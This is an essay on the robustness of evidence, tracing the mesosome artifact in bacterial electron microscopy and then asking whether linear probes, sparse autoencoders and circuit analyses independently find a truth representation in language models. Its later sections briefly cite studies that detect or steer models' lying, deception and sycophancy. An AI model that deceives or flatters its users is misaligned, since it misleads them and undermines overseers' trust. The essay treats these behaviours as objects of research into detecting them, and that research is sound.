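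Laboratory equipment can fail in the same way. In a 1937 animal study, hunger and thirst scores from an activity wheel correlated at 0.87. Repeated measurements of hunger alone correlated at 0.83, and those of thirst at 0.92. The wheel gave consistent results, but its scores barely distinguished hungry animals from thirsty ones. Campbell and Fiske attribute most of the agreement to the apparatus. Wimsatt sees the models of group selection as a similar case, in which the agreement comes from a shared style of reasoning instead of shared equipment.

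A similar check is possible with Skaer's lettered grid. The electron micrograph of square P should match the fluorescence picture of square P, but not that of square Q. Suppose the knife that cut the platelets had a nick in its blade and left marks in the same place in every slice. Both microscopes might show the marks, and their pictures of square P would agree. But the electron micrograph of P would match the fluorescence picture of Q just as well, which would reveal that the marks came from the knife. Clumps from a fixative would be harder to catch, because they could lie in different places in each slice and so pass this test. To rule them out, someone would still have to look at platelets that had never been in the fixative.

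## Has agreement between instruments misled scientists, and what if they disagree?

Fixatives have misled many electron microscopists. In the 1950s and 1960s, they saw folded membranes inside many bacteria, and kept seeing them after changing how they prepared the cells. By the early 1980s, most had concluded that the preparation had produced the folds.

### Mesosomes

In 1953 Chapman and Hillier cut thin sections of *Bacillus cereus* and saw dense bodies near where a new wall was forming across the dividing cell. They guessed that the bodies helped build it. Better methods of fixing cells, mostly with osmium tetroxide, soon showed that the bodies were made of membrane, and in 1960 Fitz-James named them mesosomes. Woutera van Iterson, who ran the electron microscopy laboratory at the University of Amsterdam, took them for the bacterial equivalent of mitochondria, the compartments that supply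 plant and animal cells with energy.

Other suggested functions followed, including secretion, photosynthesis, nitrogen fixation and spore formation, which Higgins and Daneo-Moore list in *Factors Influencing the Frequency of Mesosomes Observed in Fixed and Unfixed Cells* (1974). Most of these proposals were based on where the mesosomes lay and how many there were. The most influential one concerned DNA. In 1963 Jacob, Brenner and Cuzin proposed that bacterial DNA is attached to the cell membrane, which pulls two copies apart as it grows between them. Sections of *Bacillus subtilis* seemed to show mesosomes attaching the DNA to the membrane. But nobody found an enzyme or any other chemical that clearly occurred only in mesosomes, so biochemists could not confirm what the pictures suggested.

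A second technique, freeze-fracture, became available in the 1960s. The experimenter freezes the cells, breaks them open in a vacuum, coats the broken surface with metal, and puts the metal replica in the electron microscope. The method needs no resin, stain or fixative. Yeast cells could resume growing after being frozen this way, which suggested that freezing did them little harm. Nanninga (1968) used freeze-fracture in *Structural Features of Mesosomes (Chondrioids) of Bacillus subtilis after Freeze-Etching* to describe the surface of mesosomes, which had blunt bumps that the rest of the cell membrane lacked. Two quite different techniques now appeared to support the same structure.

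The support weakened when Nanninga compared fixed and unfixed cells systematically. Young cells that he froze directly had few mesosomes, while cells that he put in osmium tetroxide before freezing had many. He published this in 1971 and suggested that either mesosomes exist but need a fixative to hold them together, or the fixative creates them.

Nanninga recalls in *Molecular Cytology of 'Little Animals'* (2023) that his conference talks met with disbelief and sometimes open hostility. He ended the 1971 paper by saying only that "some care is needed", which was milder than what he thought. According to *The Bacterial Nucleoid*, a colleague's memoir, there was disagreement in his own laboratory too. Van Iterson thought pictures of DNA threads running towards the membrane supported the 1963 model, but Nanninga was sceptical.

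### One set of counts, two conclusions

Higgins and Daneo-Moore then counted mesosomes in another species, *Streptococcus faecalis*, looking at fifty or more cells for most treatments.

| Treatment | Technique | Cells showing mesosomes |
|---|---|---|
| Glutaraldehyde, then osmium tetroxide | Thin section | 78% |
| Glutaraldehyde | Freeze-fracture | 72% |
| Osmium tetroxide | Thin section | 66–68% |
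| Osmium tetroxide | Freeze-fracture, best breaks | 65% |
| No fixative, frozen directly | Freeze-fracture | 2% |
| No fixative, chilled over ice | Freeze-fracture | 6% |
| 20% glycerol at 37 °C | Freeze-fracture | 27% |
| 20% glycerol, chilled | Freeze-fracture | 50% |

In the first four rows, sections and fractures agree to within a few percentage points. Both show slightly fewer mesosomes with osmium than with glutaraldehyde, and both show most mesosomes attached to the wall that is dividing the cell. Someone who had only these rows could have made an argument from coincidence as good as Hacking's. The argument would have been sound, since neither the knife nor the fracture produced the mesosomes, but it could not have ruled out the fixative as their cause, because every cell in those rows had been in one.

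Higgins and Daneo-Moore nevertheless concluded that mesosomes are real but hard to see in unfixed cells. They proposed that the break usually runs straight across an unfixed mesosome, which then looks like the material around it. On this view, fixatives and glycerol make the break follow the surface of the mesosome's membrane, so the mesosome becomes visible.

They had three main reasons. They had found that both fixatives quickly stop cells from making DNA and protein, so a fixed cell could not be growing new mesosomes. Mesosomes also appeared in much the same places with glycerol, which is not a fixative. And in earlier work, a drug that blocks protein synthesis had nearly doubled the area of the mesosomes, which seemed to show that the cell controls their size.

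None of these reasons is as strong as it looks. A chemical can crumple an existing membrane without the cell making anything new. Glycerol at 20% is also a harsh treatment and might disturb the membrane in its own way. As for the drug, the cell's condition may affect how badly a fixative distorts it.

Later work on damaged bacteria makes the last two possibilities more plausible. *Diaphorin, a Polyketide Produced by a Bacterial Symbiont of the Asian Citrus Psyllid* (2022) reports that mesosome-like structures were frequent in *B. subtilis* grown for twelve hours with a toxin and inconspicuous in cells grown without it. According to the paper, mesosomes are artifacts of fixation, but they often appear after treatment with antibiotics and are a sign of a damaged membrane.

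If many kinds of injury make a bacterial membrane fold, two unrelated chemicals can produce the same false structure. The shared source of error is then in the specimen, and nobody would find it by comparing the chemistry of the treatments or the physics of the microscopes. Mesosomes were artifacts even though they responded in a regular way when scientists interfered with the specimen, so such responses are weaker evidence that a structure is real.

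Higgins and Daneo-Moore tested their own proposal. If glycerol and glutaraldehyde change how membranes break, they might also change how the outer cell membrane breaks, so the researchers compared it in treated and untreated cells. They found no difference, and suggested that the mesosome's membrane may have a different composition. That was possible, but their explanation still had no direct support.

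### What the frozen sections showed

Dubochet, McDowell and colleagues (1983), in *Electron microscopy of frozen-hydrated bacteria*, used neither a fixative nor fracturing. They froze bacteria with glucose to prevent ice damage, cut the frozen cells into sections, and examined them without staining or drying. Cutting severely damaged the sections, but the damage always followed the direction of the knife, so they could recognise it. The pictures resolved details of about 3 nanometres and showed the two layers of a cell membrane 5.5 nanometres wide. The researchers confirmed that mesosomes were artifacts and found that large numbers of them appeared during fixation with osmium.

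This is a good answer to the suggestion that unfixed mesosomes are invisible, because that suggestion depended on how a frozen cell breaks, which no longer mattered here. If a picture shows a single membrane, it should also show a mesosome, which is a bag full of membranes.

The evidence against mesosomes had a shared step too, because both freeze-fracture and frozen sections require freezing. Perhaps freezing destroys delicate folds unless a fixative has hardened them first. *Creation of artifactual internal membranes during fixation of Methanobacterium thermoautotrophicum* provides some evidence against this, at least for one species. Cells fixed in 2.5% glutaraldehyde with a phosphate buffer always contained internal membranes. Cells fixed in the same concentration with a cacodylate buffer had none, and neither did cells fixed in a stronger solution of osmium. The cells without membranes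 had not been frozen, so their match with the frozen cells can't be attributed to freezing.

Some membrane folds appear even in frozen bacteria. In *Ultrastructure Analysis by Cryo-Electron Tomography Revealed Mesosomes in the Gram-negative Delftia acidovorans*, Afonso, Botting and colleagues (2026) froze whole bacteria in liquid ethane, tilted them in the electron microscope, and combined the views into three-dimensional images. They found curved folds of the inner membrane, mostly at the tips of the cells, which they say resemble mesosomes. These bacteria belong to a different group from those in the earlier dispute, so the folds are not evidence that *B. subtilis* has mesosomes. They do show that the conclusion that mesosomes are artifacts applies to particular species and preparations, and that some bacteria may really have such folds.

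### Three readings of the episode

In *Facts, Artifacts, and Mesosomes* (1993), Nicolas Rasmussen used the mesosome case to argue against robustness. Culp's *Defending Robustness* (1994) summarises his argument that for fifteen years microscopists took pictures from a variety of preparations as evidence for mesosomes, and that they did not use agreement among techniques to decide between conflicting observations. Rasmussen also saw in the case what Harry Collins had called the experimenter's regress. We need to know what result an apparatus should give to tell whether it works, but we need a working apparatus to find out what that result is.

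The 1974 paper gives Rasmussen considerable support. Higgins and Daneo-Moore had agreement between two techniques, and they explained away the disagreement when it came. They also faced something like the regress, because whether freeze-fracture can show unfixed mesosomes seems to depend on whether any exist. Dubochet and colleagues avoided the regress because they could check that their sections showed membranes without first deciding whether mesosomes existed.

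Sylvia Culp replied that a fuller reading of the research favours robustness. Culp argues that the more robust body of data eventually went against the mesosome, and that microscopists were right to use robustness as a reason for calling it an artifact. In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry* (1995), Culp added that several techniques can break Collins's circle if interpreting their data depends on different theoretical assumptions.

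This fits the end of the episode better than its beginning. By the 1980s, several methods that did not share a harmful fixative agreed that the mesosomes were missing. In the 1960s, a microscopist could reasonably have thought that stained sections and metal replicas rested on different assumptions, since people interpret them in quite different ways. If the cells had been in osmium first, though, both rested on the assumption that osmium leaves membranes unchanged. Culp's condition excludes the agreement between sections and replicas, but only after somebody has identified that shared assumption.

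Hudson (1999), in *Mesosomes*, rejects both accounts. He argues that microbiologists used "reliable process reasoning", in which they first check whether a procedure is reliable and then believe what it shows. In his view, agreement with other procedures adds little. In his 2014 book *Seeing Things*, Hudson extended the argument to other cases, including Perrin's, and held that a second method is often useful because it settles a specific doubt about the first. This is close to Schupbach's view that a new method should rule out a rival explanation.

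Much as Hudson would expect, Dubochet and colleagues begin their 1983 paper by explaining why frozen sections are faithful and mention mesosomes only later. But general reliability alone could not have settled the question. Higgins and Daneo-Moore also knew that freeze-fracture had a reputation as a baseline technique because it needs so little preparation, and they still thought it missed mesosomes, so the dispute was about whether it could show this particular structure.

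Scientists also need evidence that a technique is reliable, and some of that evidence has come from agreement with other techniques. When freeze-fracture was new, its inventors thought that the break ran along the surfaces of a membrane. Daniel Branton argued that it splits the membrane down the middle. To test this, Nanninga fractured fixed cells, thawed them, and cut thin sections through the same breaks. The sections confirmed Branton's interpretation. Hudson's account has to allow for cases like this, in which thin sectioning helped to establish what freeze-fracture was showing.

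Rasmussen argued in 2001 that philosophers were wrong to draw general lessons from such histories, and Hudson replied in *Mesosomes and Scientific Methodology* (2003). Nanninga, a laboratory scientist who followed some of this debate, found that philosophers disagree about how to think about science.

The most informative step in this history fits none of the three accounts perfectly. Nanninga used freeze-fracture on both fixed and unfixed cells. He did not need a second, independent instrument, or to assume that freeze-fracture was reliable in every respect. The comparison showed that the fixative caused the difference in what he saw, but it took about another decade to establish whether the fixative was revealing mesosomes or creating them.

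### When a failure to appear counts

Hacking accepted that some techniques do not show dense bodies, and this does not count against them in the way that empty frozen sections count against mesosomes. The difference can be put in terms of probability. Let *s* be the probability that a technique shows a structure if the structure is there, and suppose that the technique never shows one that isn't. A failure to see it then multiplies the odds that it exists by

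1 − *s*

If *s* is 0.9, someone who began with even odds should end at odds of 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If *s* is 0.1, the odds fall only to 9 to 10, or about 47%. If a fluorescence microscope is used with a dye that binds to nothing in a dense body, *s* is zero, so a dark picture does not change the odds.

Taking more pictures doesn't always resolve a disagreement. In the *S. faecalis* experiments, bad luck could not explain why mesosomes appeared in 2% of unfixed cells and 72% of fixed ones. But suppose there is a 50% chance that real mesosomes never show up in an unfixed break. Then photographing empty breaks, however many, can at most halve the odds that mesosomes exist. If the odds started even, they would fall no lower than 1 to 2. A shared error limits the evidence from agreement in the same way, and the remedy is similar too. The experimenter has to find out whether the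 technique could have shown the structure.

One way to check whether an instrument could have shown a missing structure is to use it on something similar that is certainly there. The cell membrane served this purpose in the frozen sections. Platelets from healthy people, which contain dense bodies, served it for the patients with Hermansky–Pudlak syndrome, who had almost none.

The nucleoid, the region of a bacterium that contains its DNA, behaved rather like the mesosome. It is clear in chemically fixed cells, but in frozen sections of growing bacteria, Dubochet and colleagues saw only a vague central region about as dense as the rest of the cell. A microscopist who mechanically applied the reasoning about mesosomes would have wrongly declared the nucleoid an artifact too.

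That would have been a mistake, because the DNA is certainly there. Geneticists had worked out that the bacterial chromosome is circular, and Nanninga found early in his career that an enzyme could dissolve the DNA out of fixed cells. The frozen sections didn't show the nucleoid clearly because it hardly differs in density from its surroundings, which gives it a low *s*. Mesosomes, by contrast, consist of membrane, which the sections showed well. The nucleoid's shape changes with the method of fixation, so a sharp outline in a fixed cell is not good evidence of the outline in a living one.

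### Is there a rule for conflicting evidence?

Jacob Stegenga argued in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009) that philosophers had concentrated on the fortunate special case in which different kinds of evidence agree. Usually, he said, the results either contradict one another or are so different in kind that it is hard to tell whether they conflict. Appealing to robustness does not help then, because there is no general rule for deciding how much weight each method deserves. In his example, researchers who considered the same laboratory and population studies disagreed about whether influenza spreads mainly through the air or by closer contact.

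Taking a vote among preparations is not a reliable way to settle a disagreement between them. In the table for *S. faecalis*, six of the eight preparations showed mesosomes in more than a quarter of the cells. A vote would have favoured mesosomes by six to two, and anyone could have increased the majority by trying more fixatives.

Microbiologists made progress by finding which step caused the conflict. They could do this because they could combine the techniques. They could fix a cell and then fracture it, or leave out the fixative and keep everything else the same. When two procedures are this similar, a conflict between their results helps identify the cause.

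Stegenga's objection remains serious where nobody can make such comparisons. An experimenter can't turn a study of infected animals into a study of a household outbreak by changing one step at a time. Specialists may still have good reasons to trust one study more, but others can weigh the same reasons differently. Specialists who can't explain the conflict should be less confident than if they had only the studies that agree.

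### The results that stay in the drawer

Agreement can also mislead readers if it is all they see. Suppose a laboratory tries ten techniques whose errors are independent, and each has a 30% chance of showing a structure that isn't there. The chance that two particular techniques both show it is 9%, but the chance that at least two of the ten do is about 85%. If the laboratory publishes only two results that agree, its readers will think the agreement is a fairly unlikely coincidence.

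The missing results can reverse the conclusion. Let each technique have an 80% chance of showing the structure if it is real. From the two published results, a reader would calculate a likelihood ratio of

0.8² / 0.3² ≈ 7.1

in favour of the structure. If the reader knew that the other eight had shown nothing, the ratio would be

(0.8² × 0.2⁸) / (0.3² × 0.7⁸) ≈ 1 / 3,200

which is overwhelming evidence against it. This assumes that all ten techniques could have shown the structure. If the eight were blind to it, leaving them out did no harm, but readers can judge that only if they know which techniques the laboratory tried.

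Agreement between instruments is most likely to mislead scientists when they check only whether a structure appears, as they did with mesosomes, and much less likely to when a whole pattern has to match, as in Skaer's experiment.

Selection can also happen within a single technique. Higgins and Daneo-Moore reported that freeze-fracture showed mesosomes in 65% of osmium-fixed cells, close to the 66–68% in thin sections, and concluded that the two techniques gave the same result. But the 65% came from their best fractures. They add in a note to their table that the figure was between 8% and 14% in most experiments.

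They made this choice because osmium-fixed cells usually broke badly, leaving a smeared surface on which mesosomes were rarely visible. They also excluded smeared breaks from their other counts. Their reason may have been a good one, but the close agreement between the two techniques depended on the choice, and a reader who missed the note would not have known that most of the experiments disagreed.

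## Do probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses rest on different principles?

Researchers studying the inside of an artificial neural network also have several instruments and no trusted picture to check them against. Three of the most common are linear probes, sparse autoencoders and circuit analyses. If their errors have no common source, the argument from coincidence supports a concept found with all three much as it supports Skaer's dense bodies.

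A language model is easier to handle than a platelet. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. For every token, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Anyone with a copy of the model can record the activations exactly, change them and repeat the run. Finding out what they mean is harder. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) compare the variables that matter in a network's computation, usually called features, to subatomic particles, because researchers have to posit them to explain what they can see.

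Truth is a useful test case because researchers have looked for it in language models with all three methods. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) studied whether the activations of LLaMA-2 models differ in some regular way between true statements and false ones, such as "The city of Chicago is in Canada". They used simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers.

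### Linear probes

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts a labelled property from activations. The idea comes largely from neuroscience, where researchers train classifiers on brain scans to find out what information is present at a given moment (*Understanding Large Language Models*, 2026). To build a truth probe, interpretability researchers label statements true or false, run each through the model, and record the activation at one layer and one token, such as the full stop.

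One way to build the probe is logistic regression. If *x* is the list of activations, the probability that the statement is true is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

where *w* · *x* means that each activation is multiplied by its own weight and the results added up, and *b* is a constant. A computer adjusts the weights until true statements get probabilities near 1 and false ones near 0. The researchers then try the probe on statements they had held back.

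The other way needs no adjustment. They average the activations of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

*θ* = *μ*(true) − *μ*(false)

This gives an arrow from the typical false statement to the typical true one, and the probe scores a new statement by how far along the arrow it lies.

The two arrows can point in different directions. Marks and Tegmark illustrate why with a diagram, and an example with only two activations also shows it. Suppose truth adds 1 to the first number and falsehood subtracts 1, while the topic of the statement either adds 3 to both numbers or subtracts 3 from both. True statements then lie at (4, 3) and (−2, −3), and false ones at (2, 3) and (−4, −3). The difference of means is (2, 0), which is exactly how the activations change from false to true. But classifying along this direction puts two of the four statements on the wrong side,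 because the topic changes the first number more than truth does. Logistic regression finds the direction (1, −1), which cancels the topic and sorts all four correctly.

The difference matters if someone uses the arrow to change the model. Adding (2, 0) to the false statement at (2, 3) moves it to (4, 3), where a true statement on the same topic belongs. Adding (1, −1) moves it to (3, 2), which the classifier counts as true, but this also changes the topic. Marks and Tegmark found that the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate in the larger models, but pushing activations along the difference of means usually changed the model's answers more. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, found that logistic regression was better for detecting deception and the difference of means was better for producing it. The pattern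 reversed for sycophancy, which is agreeing with a user's false claim.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers decide beforehand what a probe should look for, but a sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild activations from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) sets out the underlying assumption that an activation is a sum of vectors, each pointing in the direction of one feature present in the text. The dictionary can hold far more directions than an activation has numbers, as long as only a few are used at a time.

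An encoder first turns the activation *x* into a much longer list *f*, in which most entries should be zero:

*f* = max(0, *W*₁*x* + *b*₁)

A decoder then tries to rebuild the activation from that list:

*x̂* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Each column of *W*₂ is one arrow, and the matching entry of *f* is the amount of it to use. Training adjusts both sets of weights, over a very large number of activations, to make this loss as small as possible:

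‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ* Σ |*f*ᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total amount of all the arrows used, and *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) enforces sparsity more directly, by keeping a fixed number of the largest entries and setting the rest to zero.

The penalty affects which arrows training favours. For example, the arrows (1, 0) and (0, 1), in amounts 3 and 4, rebuild the activation (3, 4) perfectly with a penalty of 7*λ*. The single arrow (0.6, 0.8), in the amount 5, also rebuilds it perfectly, but with a penalty of 5*λ*, so training will favour it. Since the activation is the same in both cases, this preference comes from the penalty, and it is right only if the network itself works with few features at a time. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability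 Claims to Generalise*, that many different dictionaries can achieve a similarly low loss.

After training, the entries have no names, so a person or another language model describes each entry by looking at texts in which it is large. Finding an entry for truth usually means relying on true/false labels again. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) took an autoencoder with 16,384 entries for one layer of the model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and ranked the entries by how closely their arrows matched an existing truth probe. *The Hypocrisy Gap* (2026) fitted a logistic regression to the autoencoder's entries, using claims labelled true or false. The result is a probe that reads a translated activation, so its agreement with an ordinary probe would be weak evidence.

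### Circuit analysis

Circuit analysts look for the components and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Their basic tool is activation patching, which takes three runs of the model. Marks and Tegmark used a prompt with two solved examples, followed by a statement about a city and the words "This statement is:".

1. In the clean run, the statement is that Toronto is in Canada. The experimenters record all the activations.
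2. In the corrupted run, they replace Toronto with Chicago, which makes the statement false.
3. In the patched run, they use the Chicago prompt again, but at one token and one layer they swap in the activation from the Toronto run. The model then finishes its computation as usual.

If the answer moves towards TRUE, the swapped activation made a difference. A convenient score is the logarithm of the probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and the size of the effect is then

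(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

Suppose the score is 4 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 2.25 in the patched run. The effect is 5.25 / 7, so this one activation restored three-quarters of the difference.

In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found three groups of activations with large effects. The first, over the name of the city, probably represented the city. The second, at the end of the prompt, already contained the answer. The third was over the last word of the statement and its full stop, where the model had processed the whole statement but had not yet been asked about it. They proposed that the third group stores whether the statement is true.

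To identify a circuit from the influential places, researchers draw the network as a diagram. Its components are attention heads, which move information between tokens, and blocks that process each token separately. A connection runs from one component to another if the second takes the output of the first as input. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, used an algorithm that patches the connections one after another and deletes those with the smallest effect on the model's output. What remains is the circuit, provided it still does the task nearly as well as the whole model.

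Patching every connection separately is slow. *The Validation Gap* (2025) describes a shortcut that estimates all the effects from two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates how sensitive the output is to each activation. The paper uses it to look for the circuit that checks whether the solution to a simple arithmetic problem is valid. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) patches attention heads one at a time, first for lying and then for sycophancy. The heads that mattered for one tended to matter for the other, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.93 in three models.

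### What the three methods have in common

The table describes each method as researchers would usually apply it to truth.

| | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Circuit analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations read | One layer, often one token | One layer, all tokens of many texts | Many layers and components, in matched runs |
| Prompts | Labelled statements | General text for training, labelled statements to find the entry | Pairs of statements that differ in one detail |
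| Labels | Needed to fit the probe | Needed only to choose or check an entry | Needed to make the pairs and score the answers |
| Assumes that concepts are directions | Yes | Yes | Not when patching whole activations |
| Training by optimisation | Yes for logistic regression, no for difference of means | Yes | No for patching; pruning searches for a small circuit |
| Intervenes in the model | No | No | Yes |
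| Who names the result | The researcher, by choosing the labels | A person or language model, afterwards | The researcher, from the prompts and the effects |

Papers seldom state assumptions like these. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined ten papers that use such methods and found none with a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. They report the same for thirty more papers, but this is weak evidence because the coders worked from titles and abstracts, where such a section would not appear.

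Researchers often use probes to test autoencoders, a connection the table leaves out. They train a logistic probe on an autoencoder's entries to check whether the autoencoder has found a known feature, as in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025). If they then keep the autoencoder design that scores best, they have adjusted one instrument to match another. Van Fraassen raised this worry about microscopes, and it is stronger here because training sets thousands of arrows separately.

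A match is also harder to define for these methods. Skaer could compare square P in one photograph with square P in the other, but a probe gives a direction, an autoencoder gives a dictionary of directions, and a circuit analysis gives a diagram of components. We can at least compare two directions by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. In a model with 4,096 activations per token, two random directions typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 between a probe's direction and one of an autoencoder's would almost never occur by chance. But the match could still come from an error that both methods share, as with the ten matching dots.

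### The same specimen, prepared in the same way

All three methods read activations from the same model. This isn't a defect in itself, because Skaer's microscopes also imaged the same slice, and their agreement would have meant nothing if they had imaged different ones. Recording activations doesn't damage them, so there is no equivalent of the electron beam scorching the platelet.

The prompts are a more serious problem because, like the fixative, they can mislead all the methods in the same way. Marks and Tegmark found a correlation of 0.85 between the truth of plain statements about cities and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to them. If a model represented how expected a text is but not whether it is true, a probe trained on these statements would still separate the true from the false quite well. The autoencoder's entry for expected text would match the labels better than any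 other entry, so the researcher would name it "truth". Copying activations from the Toronto prompt into the Chicago prompt would push the answer towards TRUE, because Toronto is also the more expected city. All three results would seem to show that the model represents truth, when they actually reflect how expected the text is.

Negated statements can show whether a probe detects truth or only probable text. After "The city of Paris is not in", the model gives France the highest probability of any country, although it makes the statement false. The correlation between truth and probability was −0.63 for negated statements about cities and −0.89 for negated Spanish translations. Marks and Tegmark found that probes trained only to tell probable from improbable text did worse than chance on some sets of statements where this correlation was negative, whereas truth probes carried over well between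 topics in the larger models. This is strong evidence against the explanation that truth probes detect only probable text. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that their simple statements cannot separate truth from common belief. Applying another method to the same statements would not solve this problem.

The autoencoder has an advantage here because most of its training text has nothing to do with the labelled statements. The labels can't have created an entry that tracks truth, though a researcher may have picked it out by luck. If each of 16,384 entries were on or off at random for each statement, about 16 of them would perfectly match the labels of ten statements. With twenty statements, the expected number is about 0.016. Adding statements of the same kind therefore soon eliminates lucky matches, but it would not eliminate an entry that responds to expected text rather than to truth.

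General text is a kind of preparation too. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) mention a feature for refusing requests that researchers identified in chat-formatted text but that did not carry over to ordinary web text in the same model.

### The assumption that concepts are directions

Probes and autoencoders also share the assumption that a concept corresponds to a direction. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) considers the possibility that a concept has a more complicated shape. Suppose a network arranged the months of the year in a ring. A probe trained to pick out summer months would find a direction pointing to one side of the ring, and an autoencoder might find the same direction. Both would be right about that direction, but their agreement wouldn't reveal the ring. According to *Projecting Assumptions* (2025),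 each autoencoder design also builds in its own assumption about how concepts are arranged, and no single design is likely to be best for all concepts.

This resembles the models of group selection, which gave the same result because nearly all of them made the same unrealistic assumptions. The assumption seems less harmful for truth. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), a small neural network that could draw a curved boundary between true and false statements did worse than probes that drew straight ones. Truth may still need more than one direction, as *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) cites evidence that it occupies a small group of them. In that case, probes trained on different statements could find different directions without any of them being an artifact.

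Patching a whole activation avoids the assumption altogether. It copies every number, so the concept can have any shape.

### Detecting a concept and changing it

The best argument for independence is that patching intervenes on the model. Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's distinction between three kinds of question: whether two things go together, whether changing one changes the other, and whether a particular outcome would have been different if something had been changed. Researchers can answer only the first kind with a probe or an autoencoder by itself, but they can answer the second with patching.

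The difference matters when something earlier in the network affects both the activation and the answer. For example, an early layer might link Toronto with Canada and pass that information to the activations the probe reads and, by a separate route, to the answer. The probe would predict the answer very well, even though the activations it reads don't help produce the answer. Patching those activations would have no effect. So patching can rule out an explanation that neither a probe nor an autoencoder can rule out, which is what Schupbach wants from a new method.

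The methods also tend to fail for different reasons. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) attributes most failures of probes and autoencoders to the data fitting many explanations. When methods that intervene on the network fail, it is more often because the network has several routes to the same answer, so blocking one may change nothing if another can replace it. A spare route doesn't make a probe more likely to confuse truth with expected text, so these two errors are independent by Wimsatt's standard.

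Much of this independence disappears if the direction that the experimenters push along came from the probe. Marks and Tegmark also pushed activations along several probe directions and measured how far the model's answers about Spanish words moved from FALSE to TRUE, on a scale where 1 is the full difference. In LLaMA-2-13B, the difference-of-means direction from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85. But a direction from probable and improbable text that made no factual claims scored 0.70. They suspect this worked because truth and probability were correlated at 0.95 in the Spanish statements. Someone who trained a probe on a similarly unbalanced set, then confirmed it by pushing along its direction, might have concluded that two methods had found truth.

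Such a test is still worth doing because it can fail. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), a probe separated true from false premises with an accuracy of 0.77. Removing the probe's direction from the activations restored the suppressed true answer in none of 25 cases, while removing a direction associated with the false answer restored it in 11. The probe had found information about whether the premises were true, but its direction was not what suppressed the true answer.

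Even a successful patch is not conclusive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the activation from the clean run may not fit the rest of the corrupted run, so the model may end up in a state it would never reach by itself. The book recommends checking that patching restores the behaviour, that removing the component destroys it, and that the effect carries over to new examples. Circuits are also not unique. When Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task, repeated runs under the same conditions gave different connections that did the same job, so two circuits that look different may not conflict.

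Probes and sparse autoencoders are the least independent pair, since both describe activations in terms of directions and researchers often use the same labels to find truth with either. Patching whole activations differs enough from both to show whether the information at a given place affects the model's answer. But with all three methods, researchers usually take the name of the concept from the prompts. Agreement between the methods is therefore much better evidence that information at the full stop affects the answer than that this information represents truth.

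### Evidence from outside the activations

Behaviour is the most obvious alternative. In the method that *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) calls P(True), the experimenter shows the model a statement and asks whether it is correct (A) or incorrect (B). The score is

*p*(A) / (*p*(A) + *p*(B))

Asking the model whether a statement is true doesn't require choosing a layer or assuming that truth is a direction. But this test can use the same statements and labels as a probe. The model's answer is also least useful when it has been instructed to lie, which is when researchers would most like to consult its activations.

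A behavioural check can also share a source of error with the probe it is meant to test. In *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), researchers trained models to mention hints that had influenced their answers, and used a probe to detect the influence. They then used a behavioural measure to check that the improvement was not an artifact of the probe. This guards against faults in how the probe reads activations. But they had labelled the probe's training examples by comparing the model's outputs with and without the hint, so a mistake in what they counted as influence could affect both measures.

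Another source of evidence is the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, which stay the same whatever the prompt. Makou and colleagues describe a 2026 method called ACC++, which traces information through a model by analysing the weight matrices that determine which tokens each attention head attends to. It needs one run and no patching, so a mismatch between two runs can't affect it. But it still traces what happens with a particular prompt, so it is only partly independent of that prompt.

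Training data can show whether we should expect a truth direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a one-layer model on text in which true statements tended to appear with other true ones, and false with false. A model predicts the next words of such text better if it can tell the true statements from the false. The toy model first memorised individual facts and, much later, came to separate true from false along a line. They found a similar pattern in full-sized language models. This gives us reason to expect a truth direction even if no probe has found one, but it does not show which direction in a given model is the right one.

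Finally, researchers can translate activations into words. The simplest way is to feed an activation from the middle of the network directly into the model's output layer and see which words come out. When Marks and Tegmark did this with the activations at the end of their prompt, the top words included "true" and "TRUE". The words come from the model's own vocabulary, so the researcher does not supply the label. But the model was about to answer at that point anyway, and the method was less informative about the more interesting activations at the full stop. Some researchers train a second language model to describe activations in whole sentences. Its descriptions are easier to read, but it may have learned to guess plausible ones from what the activations reveal about the prompt.

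### What philosophers make of these inferences

Philosophers disagree about whether a network has one correct explanation for the methods to agree on. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think it does. On their view, a trained network contains an explanation of its own behaviour, and a faithful interpretation has to match that explanation at every step, not just produce the same outputs. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has a single true decomposition. Biologists study organisms, cells and molecules without treating one of these levels as the real one. If the same applies to networks, an autoencoder and a circuit analysis could divide the same model differently and both be right.

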